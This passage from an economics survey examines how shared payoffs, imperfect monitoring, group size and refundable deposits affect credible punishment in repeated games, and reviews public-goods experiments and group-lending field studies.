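(1 − α) × 3 + α × 1 = 3 − 2α.

| α | Cheat's loss | Punisher's loss | Ratio | Minimum δ for a self-enforcing threat |
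|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | none below 1 |

As payoffs converge, the cheat loses a third less from being punished, but the punisher loses twice as much. Sharing payoffs therefore reduces the willingness to punish more than it reduces the severity of the punishment.

The last column assumes that players threaten to impose the same punishment in the next period on anyone who refuses to punish. A player who refuses saves 1 + 2α in the current period but loses 3 − 2α in the next, so the threat works only if δ is at least (1 + 2α)/(3 − 2α). Below that value, players must rely on Fudenberg and Maskin's chain of ever harsher penalties, which fails under any cap on spending.

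Making punishment more effective per unit spent helps little when payoffs are nearly shared. If spending 1 takes k from the cheat, the ratio of the cheat's loss to the punisher's rises with k but never exceeds (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.4 the limit is 1.5, and raising k from 3 to 10 improves the ratio only from 1.22 to 1.39, whereas for selfish players it would rise from 3 to 10.

None of this matters in the donation game once α exceeds 1/4, because nobody then wants to cheat. It matters when cheating costs the partner only slightly more than the cheater gains, as on the worst days in Povey's model. Some temptation to cheat then remains until α is almost 1/2, where costly punishment is least credible.

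Fines avoid the difficulty if the proceeds go to the partner. A fine of F lowers the payer's utility by (1 − 2α)F and raises the partner's by the same amount, so the partner has no reason to waive it. The fine hurts less as α rises, but cheating also becomes less attractive. If the cheat gains G and the partner loses at least as much, the temptation to cheat is at most (1 − 2α)G. A fine equal to G, collected immediately, is enough to deter cheating at every α below 1/2. In Povey's model, where bottles are the only punishment, a fine of 1 would restore the efficiency that near-complete altruism rules out, provided someone could collect it.

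*Repeated Games With Intervention* (Xiao, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) studies communication networks in which a device monitors the users and can punish them by lowering their payoffs. The device follows a fixed rule and has no interests of its own, so its threats are credible, but its capacity to punish is limited by the actions available to it. The more it can punish, the less patient users need to be. In the donation game, for example, a device that takes z from both players in every period of mutual refusal lowers the minimum δ for selfish players from 1/3 to 1/(3 + z). Both players lose the same amount, so z counts in full at every α. The model assumes that the device observes every action.

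### Mistaking bad luck for cheating

Often players see only a result that depends partly on luck. Suppose a bad signal appears with probability q when both players cooperate and with a higher probability p when one of them cheats. The signal doesn't show who cheated, so after a bad signal both players accept a drop of D in their average future payoff. If u is the efficient payoff, the average payoff V from this arrangement satisfies

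V = (1 − δ)u + δ(V − qD).

Cheating gains g for one period and raises the probability of punishment by p − q. To deter it, the players need

δ(p − q)D ≥ (1 − δ)g, that is, D ≥ (1 − δ)g / (δ(p − q)).

Putting the smallest such D into the equation for V gives

V = u − g / (p/q − 1).

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that when punishments treat the players alike, more patience does not reduce the loss from punishing bad luck. If a bad outcome triggers punishment with probability p = 0.9 when a player cheats and q = 0.1 when everyone cooperates, deterring a player who would gain g by cheating requires a total future penalty of g/(p − q), or 1.25g, however patient the players are. Bad luck triggers that penalty in a tenth of all periods, so the average loss is g/8 per period.

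Whether the players can threaten a loss as large as D depends on their patience. If the worst future they can threaten is less than D below V, cooperation fails. In the donation game with selfish players, V is 1.875 and reverting to mutual refusal gives 0, so δ must be at least 0.4, compared with 1/3 when players see each other's actions. At α = 0.2, the temptation is only 0.2 and the loss from noise is 0.025, so the minimum δ is 0.11, compared with 0.09 when players see each other's actions.

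Noise does more harm when the only remaining temptations are small. In Nakao's model of gifts that cost a²/2, players near full sharing are tempted only to give slightly less, which is hard to detect. Suppose that a bad signal appears 10% of the time when both give what they agreed, and that a shortfall of h raises this probability by h. If they agree to give e more than they would without a threat of punishment, each has a temptation of (1 − α)e per unit of shortfall, and mistaken punishments cost each player 0.1(1 − α)e per period. The extra gifts are worth about de, where d is the gap between the best gift and the one they would make without a threat. Once α is above about 0.487, mistaken punishments cost more than the extra gifts are worth, so the players do better without any threat. At that level of sharing, they already get 99.7% of the possible surplus without one.

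Players can reduce the loss by judging several periods together. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce show that with imperfect monitoring and a low interest rate, reporting accumulated information sooner always makes cooperation harder. The formula above suggests why. Suppose the players learn nothing until the end of each review, and then punish only if every signal was bad. For patient players with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1:

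| Periods per review | Loss per period | Total penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125g | 1.25g |
| 2 | 0.063g | 12.5g |
| 3 | 0.042g | 125g |

Longer reviews waste less because mistaken punishments become rare, but each punishment must be about ten times as harsh as before. The capacity to punish therefore limits how long reviews can be. The penalty needed is proportional to the temptation g, so a smaller temptation allows longer reviews.

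### Partnerships

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, analyse two partners who can't see each other's effort. Their project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of the two efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and an effort of a costs ka². With k = 2.5, the payoffs are:

| | Effort of each partner | Payoff of each partner |
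|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the stage game | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Efficient effort | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best equilibrium of the repeated game | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Enforcing the efficient effort would leave the partners worse off than not cooperating. The project would still fail a fifth of the time, and they would have to punish each failure. When a partner withholds a little effort, their gain equals the increase in the probability of failure, so the total penalty for each failure must be 1. The expected loss from punishment is therefore 0.2 per period, which leaves each partner with only 0.2.

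The partners do better by working harder than is efficient. If each makes an effort of 0.5, success is certain, so a failure proves that somebody shirked and the partners never punish by mistake. Radner and colleagues prove that for k between 2 and 3 and any δ below 1, no equilibrium gives the partners an average payoff above 1 − k/4, although the efficient payoff is 1/k. If k is 3 or more, repetition gains them nothing. They can reach efficiency only when δ is exactly 1.

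The partners already share the proceeds equally, so their interests conflict only over the burden of effort. That conflict is enough to make the loss unavoidable, because a failure provides no information about who caused it.

### Punishing one player and rewarding another

If the partners could see one of the two efforts, they could avoid the loss. Radner and colleagues explain that only the partner whose effort is hidden then needs rewards and punishments that depend on luck. Any reward for that partner can come out of the other's payoff, so the total remains efficient. When both efforts are hidden, both partners need a reward after a success, but no outcome gives both of them more than the efficient payoff.

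Signals about both players can also solve the problem if they help to identify who cheated. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves a folk theorem for very patient players under one such condition. For any two players, there must be some combination of actions at which no deviation by one produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. The partnership does not meet this condition because less effort from either partner has the same effect on the chance of success.

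Colleagues who talk to each other may be able to work out who shirked. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studies networks in which each player's payoff depends on its own action and its neighbours' actions, and players see only their own payoffs. A player who notices a shortfall but suspects two neighbours can ask someone who is a neighbour of only one of them. Laclau proves that a folk theorem holds if and only if no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other. A team that identifies a shirker can cut that member's share of the profit, which raises everyone else's share.

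A firm in which each member's pay depends on everyone's effort does not meet Laclau's condition. Pooling pay aligns the members' interests, but it removes the information they would need to punish one member alone.

Even when players know who cheated, shared payoffs make it harder to punish the cheat and reward its partner at the same time. Suppose the punishment in the donation game is that the cheat helps for one period while its partner refuses. If the players are selfish, the cheat loses 3 and the partner gains 1, a third of the cheat's loss. At α = 0.2 the cheat loses 2.2 and the partner gains 0.2, less than a tenth of the loss, and at α = 1/4 the partner gains nothing. With a transfer of money, the partner still gains as much as the cheat loses, but the transfer has to be larger to hurt the cheat as much.

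A more general limit applies however cleverly the players target their punishments. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in any Nash equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For the signal with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, it is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), or about 7.1. At δ = 0.9, players who cooperate in nearly every period need payoffs that vary with a standard deviation of at least g/8, where g is the temptation to deviate. They therefore cannot give each other steady payoffs and strong incentives at the same time. The largest temptation that a given variation in payoffs can deter grows with the square root of detectability, so deterring a temptation a tenth as large requires only a hundredth of the detectability. Closer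 interests therefore allow cooperation with much poorer information, provided that the remaining tempting deviations don't become harder to detect at the same rate.

### Groups too large to watch

David Hume thought two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) quote him in *Repeated Games with Many Players* and work out how much patience and information a large group needs to cooperate.

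They begin with a group that sees one public signal per period, which shows only whether anybody defected. If players never make mistakes, this is enough for a group of any size, since a single defection always changes the signal. But suppose each player who intends to cooperate fails 10% of the time. In a group of 100, the chance that nobody defects is then about 1 in 40,000. The signal nearly always shows a defection, so one more makes no practical difference to it.

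Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the available information by C, the largest amount that the signal can carry about what the N players did. A signal with a fixed number of possible values has a limited C, however large the group. Their two main conditions, when each player makes independent mistakes, are:

- Cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)N/C is very large.
- A folk theorem holds if (1 − δ)N log N/C is close to zero and the group monitors its members separately.

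Patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), must grow roughly in proportion to N/C, the number of players per unit of information. Random audits come close to the best use of limited information. When a group gets a separate signal about each member, such as a rating on eBay, C grows with N, so the group's size need not be an obstacle.

The impossibility result describes how the requirements grow, but it is a poor guide to the size at which a real group would fail. With 10% mistakes, a yes-or-no signal, δ = 0.99 and a payoff range of 1, the bound rules out an average temptation above 0.1 only in groups of about 880,000 or more. Smaller groups may also fail, but the bound doesn't show that they do.

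Punishing or rewarding everyone together is far less effective. Sugaya and Wolitzky define a team equilibrium as one in which the players' future payoffs always move along a single line, as they do when the whole group abandons cooperation after a bad result. The best team equilibrium punishes everyone if the number of good individual results falls below a threshold. Mistakes alone trigger the punishment too often if the threshold is close to the average number of good results, but if it is far below the average, one player's behaviour almost never determines whether the punishment occurs, so the punishment has to be enormous.

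By their approximation, collective punishment quickly becomes unworkable as the group grows. If 10% of actions go wrong and cheating gains half the full range of payoffs, the expected number of periods, 1/(1 − δ), must be at least about 6 in a group of 100 and about 360,000 in a group of 1,000. In general, the required number grows almost exponentially with N. Large organisations that cooperate tend to single out offenders. The federation of Quebec's maple syrup producers, with more than 7,000 members, checks each member's sales and can fine offenders or seize their syrup.

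Players with equivalent utilities can only be punished collectively, because all their payoffs move together and every equilibrium is a team equilibrium. Players with nearly shared payoffs are close to this position, but they can still sustain cooperation because they have little to gain by cheating. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's approximation, the patience needed depends on the temptation multiplied by √N, so a group with a tenth of the temptation can be a hundred times as large without needing more patience. This assumes that the collective punishment remains as severe, which is more plausible if large shared stakes align the players' interests than if the players care about each other, as in Nakao's model.

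### A few players who never cooperate

If each player has even a small independent chance of being a "bad apple" who never cooperates, whatever the consequences, a large group is likely to include one. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) show in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* that this can undo cooperation among all the other players.

In one example, members of a group can work for a public good or shirk, and can also send each other money. A member who shirks and pays nobody, as the bad apples do, gets more than the group's average payoff, by an amount proportional to the share of members who behave better. If many rational members worked, the bad apples would therefore do better than the rational members. A rational member could then copy the bad apples. In a large group with an uncertain number of bad apples, one more hardly changes anyone's behaviour, so the imitator would get nearly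 the same payoff as they do. As the group grows, the only outcome left is that almost everybody shirks.

Involuntary fines solve the problem because they can push a shirker's payoff below the average. Rewards for contributors don't, even if the group can aim them at individuals. Cooperation depends on whether the group can punish defectors more severely than everybody else. In a prisoner's dilemma between randomly matched pairs who recognise each other, the rational players can defect against the bad apples and cooperate among themselves. This stops working if each act of cooperation also benefits the whole population by enough, because the bad apples enjoy the benefit too. So a larger common benefit, which brings the players' interests closer together, can make exclusion useless as a punishment.

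### A known end, and refundable deposits

When players in the donation game know which period is the last, nobody helps in that period, because they have no future help to lose. Cooperation then unravels backward through the earlier periods, however patient the players are.

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) restores the threat of punishment by giving players something to lose when the game ends. After each period, every player may pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary. The intermediary then returns the deposits at the end of the game, but the first player to deviate forfeits its own. After any deviation, including a missed deposit, everyone reverts to the stage-game equilibrium that is worst for the player responsible.

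A two-period donation game illustrates this. In the first period, both players help, receive 2 and deposit 1. In the second, they help again, receive 2 and get their deposits back, for a total of 3. Refusing in the second period also yields 3 but forfeits the deposit, so a player gains nothing by it. A player who refuses in the first period gets 3 and nothing afterwards, whereas keeping to the plan is worth 2 − 1 + 3δ. The plan therefore works if δ is at least 2/3. With three periods and a deposit of 0.5 after each of the first two, a δ of 1/2 is enough. As the game gets longer, the minimum δ approaches 1/3, its value in the infinitely repeated game.

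For the prisoner's dilemma, Salizzoni and colleagues prove that the stake must at least equal the temptation to defect in the last period, however patient the players are and however long they play. Their general theorem covers any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its worst stage-game equilibrium payoff, if the players are patient enough and the game is long enough. Small deposits can accumulate into a large stake at little cost, because the players get the money back and lose only the interest.

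If players can deposit no more than they earn in each period, they may still need a long time to build a large enough stake when the project's returns are low. For example, in a public goods game with eight players, the group multiplies each contribution by λ and shares it equally. Full cooperation pays each player λ − 1, and the temptation to defect is 1 − λ/8. At λ = 1.1, each player earns 0.1 per period and needs a stake of 0.86, which takes at least nine deposits before the last period. At λ = 7, each player earns 6 per period and needs a stake of only 0.125.

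In the same game, deposits can support milder punishments. Players with largely shared payoffs have good reason to avoid reverting to universal defection, which would destroy the public good for everyone. Salizzoni and colleagues let some players keep contributing after a deviation, and these players' own deposits give them the incentive to do so. The deviator also benefits from these contributions, so the initial stake has to be larger.

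Salizzoni and colleagues do not specify who receives a forfeited deposit. The recipient makes no difference to selfish players, but it matters when players care about each other. A cheat who forfeits a deposit of F loses (1 − α)F if it goes to the intermediary, but only (1 − 2α)F if it goes to the partner. At α = 0.4, a deposit paid to the partner would have to be three times as large to impose the same loss. Paying the partner has an advantage when signals are noisy, because deposits forfeited by mistake stay within the group.

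The scheme depends on an intermediary that sees every action, keeps the deposits safe and follows the refund rule. The players need no commitment, because in equilibrium they prefer to pay their deposits. But a player who never cooperates won't pay a deposit either, and under Salizzoni and colleagues' rules a single missed deposit ends cooperation for everyone.

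## Experiments with people

Experimenters can set temptation and punishment separately and pay people according to what they do. Most use the public goods game or the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with strangers as players.

### The return on each unit given

In a public goods game, every player receives k for each unit that anyone puts into the pot. Economists call k the marginal per capita return, and it measures how far the players share what they contribute. A player gains 1 − k by keeping a unit instead of contributing it, so at k = 1 there is no conflict between a player's own interest and the group's.

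If everyone stops contributing after a cheat, each player loses kN − 1 per period for every unit they could have given, where N is the number of players. The minimum δ for selfish players is therefore

δ = (1 − k) / (k(N − 1)).

With four players, the minimum discount factor at which the threat of reversion sustains cooperation is 0.5 at k = 0.4 and 0.14 at k = 0.7. Raising k brings payoffs closer together by enlarging the common stakes, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's two-part service game. This reduces the temptation to defect and increases the loss from reversion.

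People give more when k is higher, up to a point. Van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020, *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions in the one-shot public goods game*) recruited 648 people online and put them in groups of three. Each person played ten games at one of twelve values of k, with new partners every time and no way to punish. Contributions rose steeply until k was about 0.55, then more slowly, and levelled off above 0.7 at about 63% of what people could give. Even at the highest k, 0.833, where a player who keeps a unit gains only 0.17 and costs the other two 1.67 between them, people kept more than a third of their money.

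Contributions also fell less over the ten games when k was high, from 68% to 61% at k = 0.833 compared with 38% to 17% at k = 0.367. Some of the response to k may therefore come from experience. The response was weaker in the first game, and *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2023) found none among people who made a single decision.

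Many people cooperate in such experiments even though a selfish player would not. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a two-player experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries, in which about two thirds chose to cooperate. Participants' choices depended on what they expected others to do and what they thought people ought to do, as well as on their preferences.

### How strong a punishment has to be

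In 2000, Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to the public goods game, in which players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce the others' earnings. Contributions usually decay without punishment, but they didn't in this version, and people punished even when the groups changed every period. Fehr and Gächter found a similar benefit to cooperation in a 2002 experiment, where each unit spent on punishment took three from the target.

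Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, varied only the strength of punishment, meaning the amount the target loses for each unit the punisher spends. The 120 participants, at two London colleges, played in fixed groups of four. Each player had 20 units to keep or contribute in each of ten periods, with k = 0.4. Six groups played at each strength, and another six played without punishment. Players earned £11.10 on average.

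The last column below is calculated from the contributions and payoffs. It includes what the punishers spent and what their targets lost.

| Strength | Average contribution (out of 20) | Payoff per period | Payoff in periods 6 to 10 | Cost of punishment per player per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 23.9 | 25.3 | 3.2 |
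| 3 | 15.9 | 26.2 | 29.1 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 28.1 | 29.1 | 2.1 |

Contributions declined over time at punishment strength 1, stayed roughly constant at 2 and rose at 3 and 4. In the last two periods, 40% of players gave nothing at strength 1, compared with 6% at strength 4. Only strengths 3 and 4 raised total earnings significantly above those of groups without punishment. With six groups at each strength, the threshold is only approximate. At strength 2, one group gave an average of 19.3 units and another 5.3.

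Initial contributions did not differ significantly between the treatments. In the models, a credible threat deters cheating before anyone has to carry it out, but these players seem to have needed to see the punishment first, which reduced payoffs in the early periods.

The amount players must spend to deter withholding helps to explain the threshold. A player who keeps all 20 units gains 12. To cancel that gain, the other three must spend a total of 12 units at strength 1, but only 4 at strength 3. In general, they must spend (1 − k)/strength for every unit withheld. If the threshold depends on this amount, closer payoffs can substitute for stronger punishment. Deterrence at strength 1 with k = 0.8 would require the same spending as at strength 3 with k = 0.4.

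On average, the players punished enough to make free riding unprofitable. Across the four strengths, each partner took about 0.37 more from a player for every unit that player gave below the others' average. Three partners together therefore took about 1.1 for a unit that was worth 0.6 to keep. But this average does not reflect strength 1, where free riding spread despite the punishment. Players at that strength bought 300 punishment points in all, about three times as many as at strength 4, but took less from their targets.

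In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied how much punishment cost the punisher and how much it took from the target, and they recruited participants beyond the usual student volunteers. In an earlier version, which has "demise" instead of "maintenance" in its title, they conclude that cooperation breaks down when punishment is relatively expensive or has little impact, which agrees with the London results.

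### What punishment costs the group

Higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings, because punishment costs both the punisher and the target money. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that groups often earned less when they could punish, including in both of Fehr and Gächter's experiments. But earnings in groups with punishment tended to rise during a session as people cooperated more and punished less. In the London experiment, groups with punishment of any strength earned more on average in the second half than groups without it.

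When people play for long enough, punishment seems to raise payoffs only in groups that can talk, according to the largest experiment on the question. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, reports the experiment, which had 7,100 participants recruited online and varied fourteen features of the game at once. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds, with k between 0.06 and 0.7 and a punishment strength between 1 and 4. For each combination of the other features, some groups could punish and others could not.

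In the first wave of 320 conditions, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. Efficiency here is the share of the possible gain from cooperation that a group keeps after paying for punishment. A second wave tested 20 new combinations with 8 to 12 groups in each condition. Efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68 on average, which could be due to chance, but the effect varied widely between settings. Punishment lowered efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

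Whether people could chat was by far the best predictor of punishment's effect. Removing it from the model raised prediction error by 60%, more than three times as much as removing any other feature. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when people could chat, and less so when they could see each other's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets groups agree on what to expect of each other and avoid arbitrary or excessive punishment.

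A higher k made punishment slightly more beneficial, as the price of deterrence would suggest, but the effect was too small to improve the predictions. This is hard to reconcile with the London experiment, and Alsobay and colleagues offer two explanations. The strength of punishment may matter less than the setting in which people punish, or their model may have fitted chance patterns in the first wave of data.

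The London groups also started much lower on the same efficiency scale, at 0.23 without punishment, so they had much more room to improve than groups that started at 0.71. They scored 0.19, 0.33, 0.51 and 0.67 as the strength of punishment rose from 1 to 4. Strong punishment may be most useful where people contribute little without it, which is less likely when their payoffs are nearly shared.

Neither experiment tests that directly. Alsobay and colleagues unusually vary k and punishment strength together, but even at their highest k, 0.7, a player gains 0.3 by keeping a unit. Giving all group members equal returns is another simplification. In *Punishment in a Linear Public Good Game with Productivity Heterogeneity*, Tan (2008) gave members of the same group different returns and found that punishment raised their contributions but not their welfare.

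### Whether closer payoffs weaken the threat

According to the models, people who share each other's payoffs should be less willing to punish. A high k doesn't create this reluctance, because players share only the pot. Only the target loses the money that a punishment takes away, and the punisher loses only what they spend to punish.

People may even punish more at a high k, since free riding then does more harm. *Strong reciprocity and team production* (Carpenter, Bowles and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment with 172 students at the University of Massachusetts, in groups of four or eight and with k at 0.3 or 0.7. All the groups could punish, at a strength of 2, and their members changed every period for ten periods. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that, for the same amount of free riding, raising k from 0.3 to 0.7 increased what an individual spent on punishment by nearly 1 unit,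 out of an endowment of 25. The same increase in k cut the temptation to free ride by more than half.

Fuster and Meier found the opposite when they reduced the temptation to free ride in another way, by giving contributors a private reward on top of their share of the pot. People then punished free riders less harshly, which offset the smaller temptation, and average contributions were no higher than without the reward. But a private reward doesn't give players a stake in each other's earnings, so a change of attitude, such as less sympathy for the victims of free riding, could also explain the result.

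Differences between individuals provide more direct evidence. Carpenter and colleagues estimated each student's altruism from how much they would give if their partners had given nothing in the previous period, and their reciprocity from how strongly they responded to what partners gave. Students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment, while those who were one standard deviation more reciprocal spent 0.31 standard deviations more.

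The effect of altruism is in the direction the models assume, but it is small and uncertain. Only about half of the individual altruism scores differed significantly from zero. When Carpenter and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise scores, the effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.15, depending on which scores they used for the weighting.

Hwang and Bowles point to a similar pattern in Gächter and Herrmann's experiments with adults in Russian towns and villages. Those who gave more to the public good punished low contributors less, after controlling for what others gave, how far the target fell short and many personal characteristics. However, people who give generously to strangers may differ from others in many ways, so these comparisons don't show that making the same two people care more about each other would make them more reluctant to punish.

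### Repeated games with mistakes

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can punish by withholding help, so they don't need a separate punishment stage. Earlier laboratory work by Dal Bó and Fréchette, among others, found that experienced players cooperate much more when cooperation pays better and when future rounds count for more. Both changes increase what a cheat stands to lose relative to the gain from cheating. Equilibrium theory predicts behavior imperfectly, since some people cooperate where no equilibrium supports it and others defect where one does.

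In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) studied 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area, who played a repeated donation game with mistakes. Helping cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session, and 30 units were worth a dollar. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another with the same partner. The computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players knew when it had reversed their own choice, but couldn't tell whether a partner's refusal was deliberate.

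Afterwards, each player decided how to split $6 with a participant in a later experiment. Dreber and colleagues used this dictator game, in which the recipient has no say, to measure altruism. The minimum δ below is calculated for selfish players who never make mistakes.

| Benefit of help | Minimum δ without mistakes | Can players sustain cooperation with mistakes? | Does giving predict cooperation? |
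|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 0.25 | Yes | No |

A δ of 7/8 is above all four thresholds, so without mistakes selfish players could cooperate in every session. With mistakes and a benefit of 3, the only equilibrium is to refuse every time. Mistakes rule out cooperation where the temptation is largest relative to the loss, as one would expect from the theory of imperfect monitoring.

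When cooperation brought higher benefits, players were more likely to wait for several refusals before punishing. Many did so, and they earned a lot by waiting. Their patience resembles the longer reviews that reduce mistaken punishments in Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's theory.

Generous people cooperated more than others only in the sessions with a benefit of 3, where players had no selfish reason to cooperate. The other sessions even showed weak signs that people who gave little in the dictator game were less likely to always defect. Most players also said that maximising their own long-term earnings mattered more to them than helping their partner.

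This suggests that ordinary differences in altruism matter little once the threat of losing cooperation is strong enough. But the experiment measured the altruism people already had, and did not have them share earnings. At a benefit of 3, a player needs a sharing weight of at least 0.4 for the temptation to defect to disappear, which is a lot of concern to have for an anonymous partner. Nearly shared payoffs would put every player close to that level or above it.

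### Punishing out of anger

Punishment looks strategic in the prisoner's dilemma partly because players who punish by withholding help save money immediately. When people have to pay to punish, many still do so with nothing to gain. Hwang and Bowles describe an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which people played once and each unit spent on punishment took only one unit from the target. Punishing could not change later behaviour or narrow the gap in earnings, but 60% of cooperators still punished defectors.

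Fudenberg and Pathak ruled out another strategic motive in a repeated game by keeping all punishments secret until the session ended. People still punished free riders, even though they knew their targets would find out too late to respond.

Nikiforakis and Normann also saw punishment in the last period, when selfish players should neither contribute nor punish. Nine of the 24 players at strength 4 punished somebody in that period, compared with two at strength 1. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a punisher in their experiment spent 0.5 to take 1 from a free rider, who then contributed only about 0.21 more over the rest of the session. The punisher recovered at most part of the cost, though the other players benefited too.

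Anger can make a threat credible even when carrying it out hurts the punisher. It could therefore make threats credible between people with shared payoffs, who should otherwise be unwilling to punish, provided that they get as angry with a friend or partner as with a stranger. These experiments can't show whether they do, because most players were anonymous to each other and shared nothing outside a session of an hour or two.

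People who punish out of anger may also choose the wrong target, or provoke anger in return. In Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, free riders gave more after others punished them, but people who had given more than average gave less after being punished. The London experiment hid the punishers' identities, so nobody could retaliate. In another experiment, Nikiforakis let players punish their punishers. Cooperation fell significantly, and the groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish at all.

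## Observation of families, firms and insect colonies

Relatives, firms that own part of a rival, and insects in a colony share interests for years or for life, unlike most participants in laboratory experiments. But whatever gives them a common interest may also affect cooperation in other ways, so comparing close partners with distant ones can mislead.

### Borrowers who guarantee each other's loans

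Banks that lend to the poor often can't ask for collateral. Some lend to groups instead and make the members liable for each other's debts, hoping that members will press one another to repay. If closeness makes people reluctant to punish, as Bernheim and Stark predicted, groups of friends and relatives may repay less reliably than groups of acquaintances.

Ahlin and Townsend (2006), in *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending*, studied 262 groups of Thai farmers who borrowed from a state-run agricultural bank. In the average group, nearly 60% of members had a close relative in the group. The bank had at some point raised the interest rate for 27% of the groups as a penalty for late payment, which Ahlin and Townsend counted as default. Default was more common where unrelated members shared more with each other, for example by lending money or working for free.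 It was also more common in groups with more relatives, though not in every version of the analysis. Default was less common in villages where defaulters risked losing their reputation or their access to other lenders.

This fits the prediction, but Ahlin and Townsend explain it differently. In their models, members who cooperate well can agree not to use penalties that would leave the group as a whole worse off. This is closer to Ali and Liu's model, in which players call off a punishment together, than to the idea that friends are too fond of each other to punish. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

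A close group that defaults together may be cooperating very well at the bank's expense. Ahlin and Townsend warn that high repayment may only mean that members punish each other more harshly than they would like.

Reverse causation is another possibility, since members might share more after one of them has bailed out another. About 10% of groups reported such a bailout, and the result for sharing among non-relatives held when those groups were excluded. Ahlin and Townsend couldn't rule out that groups with riskier incomes both share more and default more. Groups that made farming decisions jointly repaid better in several versions of the analysis, so not every kind of closeness was associated with default.

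The farmers had also chosen their partners. Ahlin (2020), in *Group lending, matching patterns, and the mystery of microcredit*, shows in theory that borrowers will match with others exposed to similar shocks. A borrower whose partner fails only when she does rarely has to pay the partner's debt. Borrowers with close ties may therefore also share similar risks, which affect repayment separately from the ties themselves.

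A lender in the Peruvian town of Ayacucho assigned partners almost at random, by putting applicants on a waiting list and forming a group whenever the list reached 30 names. *Social Connections and Group Banking* (Karlan, 2007) compared 616 women who had joined without an invitation from a member, 125 of whom had defaulted by the end of their first loan. The number of neighbours each woman had in her group was determined largely by chance. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the share of original members living within a ten-minute walk (from 6% to 32%) lowered the probability of default by 7.2 percentage points. A similar move in the share with the same cultural background lowered it by 3.9 points.

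Among the Peruvian groups, which were formed at random, closer ties improved repayment. Ahlin and Townsend suggest that a few ties may help while many do harm, which would explain the different results because the Peruvian groups had far fewer ties than the Thai groups. The two studies also measured different offences. The Peruvian groups always repaid the lender, so a defaulter took money from the other members' savings. Members had a strong reason to prevent this, even if they would have been willing to cheat a bank.

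Karlan's design doesn't show that affection improves repayment either, because neighbours can also more easily check whether a borrower is really ill or her business has failed. Women with closer ties were more likely to stay in the group after defaulting, which suggests that their partners could tell bad luck from cheating, though altruism could also explain this. Groups mostly punished defaulters by repeatedly visiting their homes or workplaces, and rarely seized property.

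Other studies found mixed effects of social ties on repayment. Karlan cites Sharma and Zeller, who found that groups in Bangladesh with more family ties had higher default rates, as in Thailand. In Guatemala, Wydick found that social ties had almost no effect on repayment and that monitoring mattered most. His *Can Social Cohesion Be Harnessed to Repair Market Failures* (1999) describes the groups as small insurance networks and juries, which helped members in genuine difficulty and threatened reckless ones with expulsion. Cassar and colleagues found that trust and similarity among members improved repayment in experimental lending games in South Africa and Armenia.

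### German cooperatives in Ireland

In the 1890s, reformers brought Germany's Raiffeisen cooperatives to Ireland. These were small rural banks that relied on neighbours to judge and supervise one another's loans. They had done well in Germany, but they had almost disappeared from Ireland by the early 1920s. According to Nakao, *A Failed Institutional Transplant* (Guinnane, 1994) attributed the failure partly to the closeness of Irish borrowers, which weakened their implicit threats against defaulters.

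But Ireland differed from Germany in many other ways, and Guinnane also blamed poor management and competition from established banks. In *Raiffeisenism abroad*, Colvin and McLaughlin (2013) compare Ireland with the Netherlands, where cooperatives arrived at about the same time and flourished. They attribute the difference to competition and funding. The Dutch banks faced few established lenders and largely financed themselves, while the Irish banks entered a crowded market. History Ireland's *Irish Credit Unions* likewise lists too few deposits, dependence on the state and inadequate controls among the Irish banks' weaknesses.

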